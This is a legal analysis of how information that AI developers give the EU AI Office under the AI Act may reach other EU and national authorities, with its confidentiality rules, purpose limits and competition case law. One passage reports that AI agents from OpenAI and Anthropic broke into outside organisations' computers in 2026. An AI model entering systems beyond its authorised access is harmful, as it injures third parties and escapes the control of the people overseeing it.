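# How information AI developers give the EU AI Office can reach and be used by other EU and national authorities

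## What developers tell the AI Office and who else may want it

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have taken effect in stages since then. It requires companies that develop the most capable AI models to document them, test them for serious risks and report accidents. Most of that information goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office has no legal standing of its own. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act's current definitions, under which every reference to the AI Office means the Commission.

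The information developers give the AI Office often reflects badly on them. A developer that explains how its model went wrong may also be describing a breach of data protection or criminal law, and other authorities enforce those laws. One remedy would be a firewall, which is a rule or promise that information given for safety purposes will not reach those who enforce the law, or will not be used by them. How useful a firewall at the AI Office would be to a developer depends on who else has reason to want the information and how they could get it.

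### Models and systems

The Act sets different rules for general-purpose AI models and the AI systems built on them, and mostly assigns them different supervisors. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks. The usual example is a large language model. An AI system is a product or service that runs on one or more models, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

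Under Article 88, the Commission alone supervises and enforces the rules for models, and it entrusts this work to the AI Office. All providers (the Act's term for companies that develop a model and put it on the market under their own name) must meet the basic duties in Article 53. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also meet the heavier duties in Article 55. A model generally falls into that class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, an amount of computation that only the largest training runs reach.

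Supervision of AI systems is more divided. By default, a national market surveillance authority in each Member State enforces the Act's rules on AI systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of July 2026, made a large exception. According to *Article 75*, the amended text on the European Commission's public guide to the Act, the AI Office now has exclusive competence over systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise systems built on a company's own model in some fields, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and products such as toys and medical devices.

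The AI Office normally supervises an assistant that a developer builds on its own model, while a national authority supervises a recruitment tool that another firm builds on the same model. A flaw in the model may matter to both authorities.

The duties also took effect before the Commission could enforce them. Providers have owed the model duties since 2 August 2025, though those with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to bring them into compliance. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including artificial intelligence authority governance* (2026). On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information from model providers, evaluate their models and fine them. A procedural regulation on evaluations and fines followed on 10 August 2026, according to the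 Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

For a year, developers owed the AI Office information that it had no power to compel. Article 113, which sets the dates when the rules apply, does not bar the use of documents from that year in later proceedings. The main rules for high-risk systems apply later still, from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those rules are much of the reason national authorities are interested in the models underlying products.

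### What reaches the AI Office

| Disclosure | Basis | What sets it off | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk test | Article 52 | Meeting the test, or learning that the model will; two weeks to notify | Yes |
| Technical documentation | Article 53, Annex XI | A request | Yes, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Serious-incident report | Article 55 | An incident | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
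| Safety and Security Model Report | Code of Practice | The approach of a market launch | Only for companies that sign the Code |
| Answers to a request for information | Article 91 | A Commission request | Yes, on pain of a fine |
| Access to the model | Article 92 | A Commission decision | Yes, on pain of a fine |
| Informal talks and volunteered papers | Structured dialogue, or no formal basis | An invitation, or the developer's own choice | No |

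The technical documentation gives a fairly complete description of a model. Annex XI of the Act requires it to include the model's architecture and number of parameters, and the computation and energy used in training. It must also give the type and provenance of the training data, and explain how the developer obtained and filtered the data and what it did to detect bias. For a model with systemic risk, the developer adds its evaluation results and a description of its adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

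Incident reports are more sensitive. The Act defines a serious incident as a malfunction of an AI system that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition also includes the "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Almost by definition, the AI Office learns from a report of this last kind that somebody may have broken a law that another authority enforces. Article 55 requires the developer to inform the AI Office "and, as appropriate," national competent authorities, so the AI Office may not be the only recipient even at the start.

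Much of the detail comes from the July 2025 *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which companies may sign to show that they meet their duties. According to the European Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models carry systemic risk. The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mainly addresses the four duties in Article 55. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists these as evaluating models, assessing and mitigating systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping models secure.

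Before putting a model on the market, signatories send the AI Office a Model Report that sets out the systemic risks they identified, their analysis and their mitigations. They also agree to deadlines for reporting incidents, which the law firm BCLP gives as two days if a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) makes clear that these deadlines come from the Code. BCLP attributes them to the Act, but Article 55 requires only reporting "without undue delay". According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signatories commit to tracking and reporting incidents throughout a model's life, including before deployment.

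Developers submit Model Reports under the Code, which they don't have to sign. A developer that doesn't sign must still assess its systemic risks and convince the Commission by other means that it has done so, and the Commission can demand the resulting documents under Article 91. The main things a non-signatory avoids are the fixed format and timetable.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, a formal request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider must then supply the information. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

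If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation of August, also allows access to the model's weights (the numbers that are set in training and determine the model's behaviour), the computers that host it and everything the developer's own employees can reach. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which could leave the developer with no record of what the Commission saw.

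The AI Office can invite a provider to a "structured dialogue" before it makes a request, and a company can also send whatever it likes. These exchanges are informal, but the AI Office is still the enforcer throughout. Under the procedural regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue is one of the steps that restart the five-year limitation period for fines. People who voluntarily supply documents for proceedings also thereby agree that the company under investigation may have access to them, within the regulation's limits on access to the file.

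An early example came in the summer of 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computers. The two companies volunteered documents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent requests for information, according to *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026). *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays Euronews' account. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). As of 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies and could open formal investigations within the month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

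The AI Office also gets information from sources other than developers. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* describes a complaint form for the public, a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, and a tool for whistleblowers. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the AI Office may refer a public complaint to a national market surveillance authority.

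### Who else would want it

A national market surveillance authority would look for test results that cast doubt on a product it oversees, such as evidence that the underlying model tends to invent qualifications when it summarises a CV. Data protection authorities, the independent national bodies that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would read the description of the training data to find out whose personal data was used. Equality bodies and other fundamental-rights authorities would be interested in the bias tests.

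Competition authorities would be more interested in a developer's contracts than in how its model behaves. For example, an exclusive deal for chips, cloud capacity or training data might shut rivals out. Regulators of online platforms would want to know whether a developer had foreseen that a chatbot inside a social network would spread illegal material. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also enforces the law in both fields, so the authority that wants the information may be another Commission department.

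A safety report can also interest prosecutors. If an AI agent enters a third party's computer without permission, they may want to know whether anyone is criminally liable. The Omnibus also overlaps with criminal law. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) notes that the same conduct may violate criminal law and that the ban does not preclude prosecution.

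### How a fact can travel

Suppose a new model's documentation records that some of the training data came from a patients' forum, where people discuss their illnesses under their own names. A data protection authority would like to know this. It might find out in three ways, and a firewall at the AI Office affects some of them more than others.

The AI Office could pass the document on. It would need a legal gateway, meaning a provision that permits or requires one authority to give information to another. It would also have to respect the confidentiality duty in Article 78 and, for some of what it collects about AI systems, the purpose limit in Article 75a(8). A firewall is most useful here, because the AI Office can promise not to make a transfer that the gateway merely permits, although a statute that requires the transfer would override that promise. The Omnibus created one compulsory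 gateway. When a provider reports a serious incident involving a high-risk system that the AI Office supervises, the AI Office must promptly send the relevant information to the market surveillance authority of the provider's home Member State.

The information could also reach another authority without the document. An official at the AI Office might mention to a counterpart that the patients' forum is worth asking about. Or the data protection authority might read the documentation on condition that it never cites it, and then open its own investigation. In both cases the authority uses the information as a lead. Using it as evidence would mean relying on the information itself to prove an infringement. A firewall that only forbids handing over documents would not cover the official's remark. If it only forbids use as evidence, the authority could still investigate, because it would gather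 all the material for its final decision itself. Drafters could word a firewall to forbid leads as well, but a breach would be hard to prove, because the developer would have to show that the investigation began with the AI Office's papers and not with a complaint, a whistleblower or a newspaper article.

Finally, the data protection authority could bypass the AI Office and use its own powers under the GDPR to order the developer to produce its records of where the training data came from. A promise by the AI Office would not prevent this, because it binds only the AI Office and the developer still has the records. Protection against such an order would have to come from a rule that binds the data protection authority.

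The AI Act probably makes this last route easier because it requires developers to write down things they might otherwise not have recorded. They must prepare the Annex XI documentation even if no one asks to see it. If a developer is established outside the EU, its EU representative must keep a copy available for ten years to the AI Office and the national competent authorities, which are the market surveillance authorities and the bodies that oversee product certifiers. This duty gives a data protection authority no right to the copy unless its government has also made it a market surveillance authority, but it can read Annex XI to learn what to ask for.

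## The confidentiality and purpose rules that bind the AI Office

Confidentiality duties and purpose limits are easy to confuse because EU laws often put both in one article headed "Professional secrecy". A confidentiality duty bars the holder of information from revealing it to people not entitled to it. A purpose limit restricts what the holder may use the information for, even if nobody else sees it.

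In the patients' forum example, if the AI Office named the forum in a published decision against the developer, it would be using the information for the purpose for which it asked, but it might breach its confidentiality duty. If it instead gave the documentation privately to a data protection authority, which then fined the developer under the GDPR, the information might stay secret among officials, but it would have been used for a different purpose. A developer worried about such a fine needs a purpose limit. The AI Act gives developers plenty of confidentiality, but it contains no express purpose limit for what they tell the AI Office about their models.

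### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 is the Act's general confidentiality rule. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, it binds the Commission, market surveillance authorities, notified bodies (which certify products before sale) and anyone else involved in applying the Act. They must respect the confidentiality of whatever they obtain "in carrying out their tasks and activities". The rule applies however they obtained a document, so it also protects what a developer volunteers.

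Paragraph 1 lists the interests that confidentiality must protect. The first is the developer's interest in its intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. An exception applies where the EU's Trade Secrets Directive permits disclosure, for instance to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. The other interests are mostly those of public authorities, and include the effective implementation of the Act, national security and "the conduct of criminal or administrative proceedings". This last item probably means that officials must not leak details that would spoil an investigation. Still, because the rule exists partly to protect such proceedings, it would be odd to use it to keep evidence out of them.

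*Recital 167*, which explains Article 78, gives "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities as its aim. An authority will hand over a file more readily if it expects the recipient to keep it secret, so confidentiality partly serves to help authorities exchange information.

Article 78 doesn't settle whether giving a document to another authority counts as disclosing it, but Article 75(2a) suggests that it does. When the AI Office takes up a case at a national authority's request, it must keep that authority's country informed "without disclosing any confidential information". The drafters evidently thought that one authority could disclose confidential information to another. If so, the AI Office needs a legal gateway before it sends a developer's confidential information to an outside authority, and how well that information is protected depends on how many gateways exist.

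The duty of confidentiality restricts sharing within the Commission much less than sharing outside it. An AI Office official who shows a file to a colleague in the competition department has arguably not disclosed it, since both work for the Commission.

### Requests, deletion and exchange

Under Article 78(2), authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers. The provision doesn't mention models, but CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), a response from a technology trade association, applies the test to requests for access to them. That seems right, since Article 78(2) covers the Commission and refers to all its powers under the Act.

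The test controls what an authority may ask for. The AI Office could not demand a list of scraped websites merely because a data protection authority wanted it. But if the AI Office needs the list to check the developer's documentation, the request passes the test, and the test does not restrict what happens to the list afterwards.

The same paragraph requires authorities to secure the data and to delete it once they no longer need it "for the purpose for which it was obtained". This is the closest Article 78 comes to a purpose limit. The AI Office couldn't properly keep a closed file just in case a prosecutor wanted it one day. But deletion may come late, because the five-year limitation period for fines restarts with each investigative step, up to a maximum of ten years (longer if a case goes to court). Until then the AI Office can usually find a reason to keep the file, and the deletion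 duty doesn't forbid using the data for another purpose in the meantime.

Article 78(3) sets a stronger rule for certain high-risk systems that police, border, immigration or asylum authorities use. If disclosing information that authorities have exchanged in confidence would endanger security, the holder must first consult the national authority that supplied it and the organisation using the system. Article 78 gives model developers no comparable right, so the Commission doesn't have to consult a developer, or even tell it, before sending the developer's papers to another authority.

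Under paragraph 4, the confidentiality rules in the preceding paragraphs do not affect the rights and obligations of the Commission, the Member States and "their relevant authorities" to exchange information and issue warnings. Nor do they affect the duties of "the parties concerned" to provide information under national criminal law.

This paragraph of Article 78 preserves legal routes for sharing information that exist elsewhere and creates none of its own. It is unclear which routes it preserves. A developer would argue that it covers only exchanges under the AI Act and market surveillance law. The text has no such restriction, and "relevant authorities" is broader than "market surveillance authorities", a term the drafters used freely in the same article. It is therefore safer to plan for the wider reading, under which Article 78 does not stop the Commission from sharing a document with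 an authority if any EU law allows it.

Under paragraph 5, the Commission and Member States may also give confidential information to regulators outside the EU, provided they have confidentiality arrangements with those regulators that guarantee adequate secrecy. The paragraph sets no condition on what the regulators do with the information.

### Secrecy elsewhere in the Act and the Treaty

Article 78 appears among rules that mainly concern AI systems, so the drafters repeated its confidentiality duty for models. Articles 53(7) and 55(3) require the AI Office to treat information and documentation it obtains under those articles, "including trade secrets", in accordance with Article 78. These provisions make clear that the duty covers technical documentation and incident reports, but they add no rules on how the information may be used.

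Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) applies to EU officials whichever law they are working under. It forbids them to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular information about companies, their business relations and their costs, even after they leave their posts. As a treaty rule, it ranks above the AI Act. It covers what officials hear in meetings as well as what they read in documents. But like Article 78, it restricts disclosure, and any limit on use has to come from how the EU courts have interpreted professional secrecy.

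When the Act provides for a transfer, it usually binds the recipient to confidentiality as well. A national market surveillance authority that obtains model information through the AI Office under Article 75(3) must protect it under Article 78, and so must a fundamental-rights authority that obtains documents under Article 77. Neither provision limits the recipient to using the information for the purpose for which the AI Office first collected it.

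### The purpose limit for AI systems

The Omnibus added Article 75a, which sets out the AI Office's powers over the AI systems it supervises and includes an express purpose limit. Under paragraph 8, information collected "pursuant to this Article" is to be used "only for the purpose of this Regulation" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 75a*).

The limit covers answers to information requests, material that inspectors copy on a company's premises, and the access and explanations that the AI Office can order. It should also cover fact-finding that a national authority carries out on the AI Office's behalf. Voluntary answers are covered if the AI Office asked for them, because a reply to a "simple request" under Article 75a(3), which a company is free to ignore, is still information collected under the article.

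The wording of paragraph 8 does not cover some of the most sensitive material. It does not apply to reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, because developers make those reports under Article 75(1a). It also does not apply to documents that a company submits for certification under Article 75(1e) before it sells a system. A court might extend the limit, since it would be strange to protect a developer's answers to questions about an accident but not the accident report. But a developer would have to rely on the court for that protection, because the text does not provide it.

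"This Regulation" means the whole AI Act, so the AI Office may use what it learns about a chatbot in a case about the underlying model. It probably may not use the information to apply other laws, such as the GDPR, though this is not entirely clear. Article 1 says the purpose of the AI Act includes a high level of protection for fundamental rights, and data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a data protection authority could argue that a GDPR case serves the same purpose. But under that reading, the word "only" would exclude almost nothing.

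The data protection authority has a better argument under Article 77. As amended, the article requires market surveillance authorities to exchange information with fundamental-rights authorities where necessary to enforce the AI Act and "the respective other Union legislation". The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for the systems it supervises. Sharing information because the AI Act requires it is arguably a use for the purpose of the AI Act, even if the recipient then applies another law.

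Paragraph 8 also doesn't prevent authorities that apply the Act from sharing information with each other. Under paragraph 7, the AI Office can appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor AI systems, and it must share the resulting information with the relevant national competent authorities. This duty to share is in addition to the one for incident reports. Paragraph 8 is not addressed only to the AI Office, so the national authorities that receive the information should have to follow it too.

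The AI Office must also send a copy of each information request to the market surveillance authority in the company's home Member State. The copy doesn't include the company's answers, but the request has to state its purpose and specify what information the AI Office wants, so the national authority can see what it might investigate. Paragraph 8 probably doesn't restrict the use of the questions as a lead, because they are the AI Office's own and not information it has collected.

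Recital 33 of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that where the legislators have set conditions on one of the AI Office's powers, the Office may not avoid them by using a related general power in market surveillance law. The AI Office therefore shouldn't be able to gather the same information under a general power and treat it as free of the purpose limit.

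### No equivalent for models

Articles 91 and 92, which cover models, contain no sentence like Article 75a(8), and the Omnibus did not add one. It amends nothing between Articles 77 and 95, so Article 78 and all the provisions on supervising models are unchanged, as are Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's consolidated version of Article 91, dated 27 July 2026, includes a duty to state the purpose of a request but no rule on later use of the information.

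The omission is only weak evidence that the legislators wanted the AI Office to be freer with information about models. The Omnibus was a package of targeted amendments. It gave the AI Office new powers over AI systems and attached safeguards to them, whereas Articles 91 and 92 dated from 2024 and were not up for revision. The recitals on the AI Office's powers discuss systems and give no reason for treating models differently. Still, the omission means that a developer has to find a purpose limit somewhere else.

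The difference matters most to companies that build assistants on their own models. If such an assistant gives dangerous medical advice, the AI Office could ask about the assistant under Article 75a or about the model under Article 91. Only answers given under Article 75a would be subject to an express purpose limit. Recital 33 does not extend that limit to Article 91, because it concerns general market surveillance powers and Article 91 is not one of them. Companies therefore have reason to check the legal basis stated in a request before drafting a reply.

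### Whether stating a purpose limits later use

The duty in Article 91(4) to state the purpose of a request is the best candidate for filling the gap. When the Commission requests access to a model, Article 92(4) requires it to state both the purpose and the reasons. The software industry association BSA (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, calls this a "purpose-specificity requirement".

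The argument that these provisions also limit later use starts from Article 91(1), which allows the Commission to request the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. No lawful request could therefore give enforcement of the GDPR as its purpose. The company relies on the stated purpose to judge whether the request is justified and whether to challenge it. The stated purpose would be little help with those decisions if the Commission could later use the answers for something else.

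The structure of Article 75a counts against the argument that the stated purpose of a request restricts how the answers can be used, although the argument is reasonable. Paragraph 3 requires the AI Office to state the purpose of a request, and paragraph 8 separately limits the use of the answers. If the statement already restricted use, paragraph 8 would be unnecessary for anything the AI Office requests. EU competition law has the same pair of rules. The Commission also writes the statement and can choose a purpose as broad as assessing compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

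Article 91(4) therefore probably does not by itself limit the purposes for which information may be used, but it means the request will record why the Commission asked for it. A judge will need to know that reason if the EU courts apply a general principle that authorities may not freely reuse information they have compelled a company to provide.

### Information that nobody requested

A developer that volunteers documents doesn't even have a request on record that fixes their purpose, though Article 78(1) and Article 339 TFEU still protect its secrets. A structured dialogue under Article 91(2) may not help much, because that provision doesn't specify what the talks are for. Article 92(7) is a little better, since it describes talks before an evaluation as a way to learn about internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. A developer could point to that description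 if the AI Office later used the developer's statements for something unrelated.

Developers also send incident reports and Model Reports without being asked. They do so to meet their duties under Article 55, or to show that they meet them, so one can infer that the reports' purpose is the supervision of systemic risk, though the Act doesn't say so.

OpenAI and Anthropic were in this position when they volunteered documents about the break-ins of 2026. The AI Office had to state a purpose in its later requests, but the companies sent the first documents without any stated purpose. This gave them a weaker argument for restricting the use of the documents they volunteered than the use of those they had to supply. A developer can reduce the problem by asking for a formal request before it sends anything. A covering letter that sets out a purpose is some evidence of what the developer expected,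 but it doesn't bind the Commission.

### The procedural regulation of August 2026

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which governs evaluations and fines, limits the purposes for which model information can be used, but the limit applies to the company under investigation and its advisers rather than to the AI Office.

Once the European Commission has sent a company its preliminary findings, the company can ask for access to the file. The unredacted documents go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts. These advisers may not show the documents to anyone who has not signed the terms of disclosure. For three years after the investigation, they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the company or a competitor. Under Article 8(10), documents obtained through access to the file may be used only in the proceedings concerned or in related proceedings about the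 AI Act. This restriction doesn't apply to the Commission, because it doesn't obtain its documents that way. Article 8(10) would therefore prevent a lawyer from using a rival's documents in a competition complaint, but it would not prevent the Commission's competition department from using them.

Article 9(1) does bind the Commission, which may not disclose or make accessible business secrets and other confidential information that it obtains for proceedings it has opened. The wording isn't limited to disclosure to the public or to other companies, so a developer could cite it against a transfer to a national authority. But the rule doesn't apply where the AI Act provides otherwise, so the gateways remain available. It also doesn't obviously cover use by another department of the Commission. And it applies only to opened proceedings, although Article 5(2) allows the Commission to request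 information and evaluate models before it opens any. No proceedings were open against OpenAI or Anthropic when they answered the AI Office's requests, so their replies were probably protected only by Article 78 and the Treaty.

Article 9 also lets the Commission require a company to identify its secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company fails to do so, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

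Outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission must comply with Article 78 and Article 339 TFEU and maintain security protocols. The regulation also applies the necessity and deletion rules of Article 78(2) to them, but it does not expressly forbid them to use what they learn for other purposes.

### What industry asked for

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and invited comments. The responses from two large trade associations focused on the Commission's access to models and the risk of leaks. BSA wanted the Commission to limit access to what was necessary and proportionate for an evaluation's stated purpose, and to drop access to model weights. It also objected to the power to switch off a developer's logs, because the developer could then no longer check that evaluators had used their access only for that purpose. CCIA Europe asked for narrower access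 to the file, stronger security rules and a duty on experts to delete data when their contracts end. It added that disabling logs could put developers in breach of duties supervised by data protection authorities, cybersecurity agencies and financial regulators.

Neither association asked for a rule against passing information to other authorities or using it to enforce other laws. BSA came closest with its point about logs, but it was worried far more about what evaluators might do during an evaluation than about where the results might go. The associations may have assumed that professional secrecy already covered this. They may also have doubted that an implementing regulation could override provisions in the Act itself that allow information to be shared.

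The Commission changed the draft on some of the points the associations raised. The draft would have let it order developers to "disable and remove any logging measures" that could track its access. The final text lets it have logs disabled only as far as necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The minimum time for answering preliminary findings rose from 14 days to 21, though CCIA Europe had wanted at least four weeks. The associations never proposed a limit on onward use, so we can't conclude that the Commission rejected one.

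Other respondents wanted more openness. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes the confidentiality rules in Article 9 as oriented towards protecting providers. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked the Commission to publish redacted summaries of its evaluations. The final regulation doesn't require the Commission to do so.

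### How competition law and the Digital Markets Act word their limits

EU legislators had older purpose clauses to use as models, such as Article 28(1) of Regulation 1/2003, the main law on how the Commission enforces the competition rules. Under that article, information that the Commission collects through sector inquiries, information requests, interviews and inspections "shall be used only for the purpose for which it was acquired". Article 28(2) adds a separate duty not to disclose professional secrets.

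The competition clause is stricter than Article 75a(8) of the AI Act. It ties information to the purpose for which the Commission acquired it, which can be as narrow as a single investigation, whereas Article 75a(8) allows any use under the AI Act. The competition clause also has stated exceptions for exchanges within the network of competition authorities and for cooperation with national courts. A company can therefore find the main routes for sharing its information in the clause itself, whereas Article 78(4) of the AI Act preserves an unspecified set of routes.

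Article 36(1) of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, is wider in another way. Information collected under any part of that law "shall be used for the purposes of this Regulation". A clause like this in the AI Act would cover technical documentation, incident reports and answers to requests under Article 91. It might also cover some of what developers volunteer, depending on how a court interpreted "collected".

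Platforms covered by the Digital Markets Act must give the Commission an independently audited description of how they profile consumers. The Commission passes it to the European Data Protection Board, where national data protection authorities sit together. Article 36(3) of the Act expressly allows this information to be used for the purposes of the GDPR as well as those of the Act. A similar provision allows information about planned mergers to be used under EU and national merger rules.

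The Digital Markets Act expressly permits data protection authorities to use a company's report to the Commission. It needs that permission because it starts from a general limit on use. For models, the AI Act has neither the limit nor the permission, so its text leaves the question of whether GDPR enforcers may use model documentation to the gateways and to whatever principles the courts apply. This difference weakens the argument a developer could make that GDPR enforcers may not use the documentation because the AI Act lacks such a permission.

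The table shows the rules for each kind of disclosure. Article 78 and Article 339 TFEU apply to all of them, so the second column lists only additional rules.

| Disclosure | Additional confidentiality rule | Purpose limit on the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the systemic-risk test | None | None express |
| Technical documentation of a model | Article 53(7) | None express; a request under Article 91 must state its purpose |
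| Serious-incident report about a model | Article 55(3) | None express |
| Model Report under the Code of Practice | Probably Article 55(3) | None express |
| Answers to an Article 91 request | Articles 53(7) and 55(3) for documentation under those articles | None express; the request must state its purpose |
| Access to a model under Article 92 | Article 3 of the procedural regulation, for outside experts | None express; the request must state its purpose and reasons |
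| Volunteered papers and structured dialogue about a model | None before proceedings open | None express, and usually no stated purpose |
| Information obtained for opened proceedings about a model | Article 9(1) of the procedural regulation | None express; Article 8(10) binds the company and its advisers |
| Answers, inspection material and access under Article 75a (AI systems) | None | Use only for the purpose of the AI Act, under Article 75a(8) |
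| Serious-incident report about a high-risk AI system under Article 75(1a) | None | None express |

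## What EU courts allow an authority to do with information collected for another purpose

Most EU case law on reusing information comes from competition investigations. From 1962 to 2004, the Commission enforced the competition rules under Regulation 17, whose Article 20(1) provided that information from requests and inspections "shall be used only for the purpose of the relevant request or investigation". Article 28(1) of Regulation 1/2003 now imposes a similar limit. *The fine line between fortuitous discovery and fishing expedition*, a note by the law firm Steptoe, explains that the older cases still govern how this limit works.

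For AI models the AI Act has no such clause, so a developer has to argue from the principles behind the competition cases.

### How the Commission may use its own files

In October 1983, Commission officials inspected plastics producers they suspected of running a polypropylene cartel. The information they collected led the Commission to suspect producers of two other plastics, PVC and polyethylene, and in January 1987 it inspected Dow Chemical's Dutch company. Dow learned the source of the suspicion only when its court challenge was well under way. It then complained that the Commission had used information from the 1983 inspections for a different purpose.

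In *Dow Benelux NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1989), the Court of Justice agreed with Dow that the Commission may not use information from an inspection for purposes other than those stated in the inspection order. The Court thought the rights of the defence, which include a company's right to know what an investigation is about, would be "seriously endangered" if the Commission could rely on evidence unrelated to the inspection that produced it. But the Court rejected Dow's complaint, holding that the Commission may open a new inquiry to verify or supplement something it happened to find. The Court reasoned that a ban on such inquiries would go further than secrecy and the rights of the defence require, and would make it harder for the Commission to uncover infringements.

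The Commission may therefore use information as a lead for a new inquiry even when it may not use it as evidence. In the new inquiry, it may even gather the same documents again as evidence. During the polypropylene inspections of October 1983, officials copied internal documents at the chemicals company ICI, including one called "Sharing the Pain". The next month they returned with an authorisation that covered PVC and copied the documents again. ICI and another producer, DSM, objected that this was inconsistent with Dow Benelux, but the Court of Justice disagreed in a 2002 judgment known as PVC II. A document first obtained in another case is not permanently protected, because a company that receives a new request for it is in the same position as if the Commission no longer had its first copy.

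The company's protection is procedural. The second request must state its own purpose, and the company can challenge the request or argue that it doesn't cover a particular document. But if the request is lawful and covers the document, the company must hand the document over.

### Information that the Commission passes to national authorities

Spain's competition directorate accused the country's banking association and seven banks of breaking Spanish competition law in their services and commissions. The banks objected that the case had originated in information they had given the Commission. They had provided it in answers to information requests and in a notification, a form asking the Commission to clear or exempt their arrangements. Regulation 17 required the Commission to send copies of such papers to national authorities, and the Spanish competition tribunal asked the Court of Justice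 whether it could use them to impose penalties.

In *Dirección General de Defensa de la Competencia v Asociación Española de Banca* (1992), usually called Spanish Banks, the Court of Justice held that national authorities could not use either the answers or the notification as evidence. The Commission had argued that they could when applying EU competition law, though not when applying Spanish law. The Court rejected that distinction because a national case is separate from the Commission's case even when both apply the same Treaty article.

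The Commission asked companies for information to exercise its own powers, not to supply the Member States with evidence. It sent the Member States copies to keep them informed and get their comments, but receiving a copy did not entitle them to use the information. The Court of Justice also interpreted the duty of professional secrecy as restricting use as well as disclosure. An authority that lawfully holds information may not use it for a reason other than the one for which it was obtained, unless an express provision allows this.

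However, the national authorities did not have to ignore the information as if they had "acute amnesia". They could consider it when deciding whether to open their own case, and then prove the facts with evidence gathered under national law. The Spanish government had worried that a company could prevent every national authority from using a fact by mentioning it to the Commission. The Court of Justice answered that the limit covers the Commission's documents, not the facts in them.

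Under the ruling, however, an authority had to keep the information to itself, without passing it to other national authorities, and could not rely on it even in a preliminary investigation. This could be a problem for an authority that needs a judge's permission to search a company. If it cites the Commission's papers in its application, it is arguably relying on them, but without them it may have little evidence to show the judge. The ruling covers only unpublished information, so it would not stop an authority from citing facts that the Commission has published in a decision.

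In *SEP v Commission* (1994, available on the case-law database Lexploria), the Court acknowledged that a ban on disclosing information doesn't guarantee that officials who receive it will disregard it. The limit on use doesn't require them to disregard it either.

### National courts

The Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, held in *Postbank NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1996) that national courts are in a different position from national authorities. Dutch banks had agreed on a common system for processing payment forms. Two utilities that used the forms sued over the charges in Amsterdam, one of them against Postbank. The Commission was investigating the same agreement and sent the utilities its statement of objections, which sets out its preliminary case, so that they could prepare for a hearing. In its covering letter, the Commission forbade them to use the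 document for anything else, "especially in legal proceedings". Almost a year later, they asked to show it to the Amsterdam appeal court, and the Commission replied that the restriction was unfounded and no longer applied.

The Court of First Instance rejected Postbank's argument that the purpose clause in Regulation 17 obliged the Commission to keep the restriction in place. It held that the clause governed relations between the Commission and national authorities with parallel powers, not courts deciding disputes between private parties. EU institutions must actively help national courts, and the utilities had a right to argue their case. The judges presumed that a national court would protect any business secrets it received.

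Postbank still won the case. The Court of First Instance annulled the decision because the Commission had lifted its restriction without asking the banks which passages might do damage, even though they had warned that the document contained business secrets. By then the utilities had produced the document in Amsterdam, despite an interim order suspending the decision, but the Dutch judges chose to disregard the document.

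A developer could use this part of the judgment against the AI Office. Article 78 of the AI Act imposes no duty to consult the developer, but the Court of First Instance derived such a duty from the general principle, behind the competition rules, that business secrets deserve very special protection. A developer that has marked its secrets can argue that the same principle applies to it.

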